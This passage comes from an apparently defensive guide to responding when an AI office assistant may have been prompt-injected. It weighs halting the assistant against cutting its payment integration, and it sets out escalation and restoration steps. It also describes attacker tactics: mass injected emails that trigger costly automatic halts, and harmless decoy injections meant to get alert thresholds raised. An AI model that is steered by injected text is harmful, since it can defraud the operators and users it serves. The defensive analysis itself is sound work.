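Each value of r depends on where the compromise is. Halting the assistant leaves 2% of the harm if an injected instruction is misleading it, but nearly all of the harm if someone has stolen its payment key, because the thief can use the key without the assistant.

In the two-alert example without the disabling term, halting was $79 cheaper than cutting off the integration. Suppose the integration is the payment service, and cutting it off leaves 10% of the harm whether or not a key has been stolen. A 20% chance of a stolen key raises the average r for a halt from 0.02 to 0.216 and its expected loss to about $1,620, more than twice that of cutting off the integration. Even a 2% chance is enough to make cutting off the integration cheaper than halting.

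Operators should therefore estimate r separately for each plausible source before averaging. They should also consider combining options, such as pausing the assistant and revoking its payment key. A combination is more disruptive than either step alone, but it may be the only choice that leaves little harm whichever explanation is correct.

### Attackers who want a false alarm

Some attackers may only want to interrupt a company's work. If every suspicious email automatically halts the assistant that reads it, then on the example's figures, sending one to each of 50 employees could cost the company $30,000 in lost work. Holding one action for each email would cost $250.

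Network security teams faced this problem years ago. The trade magazine Network Computing described products that automatically blocked any address that seemed to be attacking. An attacker could send packets with forged return addresses covering a whole internet provider, and the product would then block all of that provider's customers. The magazine's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* advised companies to block a single packet or stream where possible, keep any longer block brief, and avoid blocking an address because of traffic that is easy to forge.

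Language models have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could exploit a safety filter's false positives to block legitimate users' requests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that none of the 41 prompt injection defences it reviewed protected availability.

This is another reason to keep automatic responses to outsiders' text narrow. An injection in an email is evidence that someone sent it, but not that the assistant followed it. If the assistant then tries to send invoices to a stranger, that is much stronger evidence, though not perfect, and can justify a broader response. A capable attacker may be able to cause that attempt too.

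The opposite danger is that people get used to false alarms and stop responding. Axelsson recalls old advice to burglars to test an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false ones. Similarly, an attacker could send harmless imitations of an injection for a week, and if the operator responds by raising the alert threshold, a real one sent afterwards may get through. Grouping near-identical alerts is better, because one person can review them together while the narrow block still applies to each.

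### Start narrow or start broad?

Defenders can start by blocking only the suspect action or tool, then take a broader measure if more evidence appears. A false alarm then causes little disruption, but a real attacker may find another route in the meantime. Defenders can instead pause everything that might be involved and release whatever proves safe, as Airlock does with tainted work. This gives the attacker less time but interrupts more people.

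The example's figures, which seem to favour starting narrow, assume that each measure lasts a full working day. If someone can investigate within an hour, and lost work falls in proportion, a halt costs $75 in lost work. After a single alert, the expected loss from a one-hour halt is $92, compared with $253 for disabling the tool for an hour, so the halt is the cheapest choice even though the alert is probably false.

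That result leaves out the chance that a false halt leads someone to disable the control. If this still happened after 5% of false one-hour halts, the halt's expected loss would be about $1,000, and shutting off the tool would again be the cheapest option. The chance may depend on timing, since an hour's pause is likely to annoy more people just before a payroll deadline than overnight.

The number of alerts also limits this approach. An assistant that reads 1,000 results a day would raise about 11 alerts, which would take 11 hours to investigate. The operator could pause the assistant only for alerts about irreversible actions, or use a quick automatic check to settle the easier cases. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers another compromise, a waiting-time policy that falls between acting on every alert and ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense for an agent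 only if a narrow block stops the dangerous action in the meantime.

For most alerts about the office assistant, starting narrow is the better default. A broad start is better when one action could do irreversible harm, the agent has many routes to it, and someone can investigate quickly. The operator could escalate in this order:

| Evidence | Measure |
|---|---|
| One alert about text the assistant has read | Hold any action that uses the text |
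| The assistant tries to act on the text | Require approval for outgoing email and calendar changes; disable payments |
| The payment service's log contains requests that the assistant didn't make | Cut off the payment integration and replace its key |
| The assistant tries another route after a block, or nobody can tell which route is dangerous | Pause the assistant |

The operator can skip steps when the evidence is strong enough.

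### When to restore access

The operator can use the same reasoning to decide when to restore access. Suppose the two alerts have raised p to 47%, and the operator has cut off the integration. An investigator then runs a check that detects 90% of compromises and raises a false alarm in 1% of clean cases. If it finds nothing, p falls to about 8.3%. With the disabling term included, that is low enough to reconnect the integration but not to re-enable the suspect tool. If a second, independent check also finds nothing, p falls to about 0.9%, and the operator can re-enable the tool while still checking individual actions.

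Running the same detector twice doesn't count as two checks, because the second run will probably miss whatever the first missed. If the assistant has been off, a lack of new alerts isn't reassuring, because the assistant has had no chance to do anything suspicious.

These probabilities apply when the operator never finds a definite cause. After a confirmed compromise, the operator should restore access only when all of these conditions hold:

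- Someone has found how the attack got in and closed that route.
- The injected text and anything derived from it are gone from the agent's context, memory and shared files.
- The operator has replaced every credential the attacker could have copied.
- Someone has cancelled or reviewed scheduled jobs and half-finished changes.
- The agent has passed a test that repeats the original attack with harmless data.

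*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) lists the stages of a response as analysing the attack, securing evidence, containing the attacker, restoring critical services and hardening the system against a repeat. For agents, at least some hardening should come before restoration, as OpenAI's failed restart in July showed.

The operator can restore access in stages. The office assistant might first read the calendar and answer questions, then draft emails for a person to send, then send email to colleagues, and payments should come last. At each stage, the operator should watch for the original behaviour until the assistant has done the kind of task that triggered it. For example, if invoices triggered it and the assistant handles them only on Fridays, the operator should watch through at least one Friday before restoring payments.

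Automatic expiry suits a narrow block after an unconfirmed alert. A broad measure after a confirmed compromise shouldn't expire by itself, because waiting doesn't remove an instruction from the agent's memory or make a stolen key safe.
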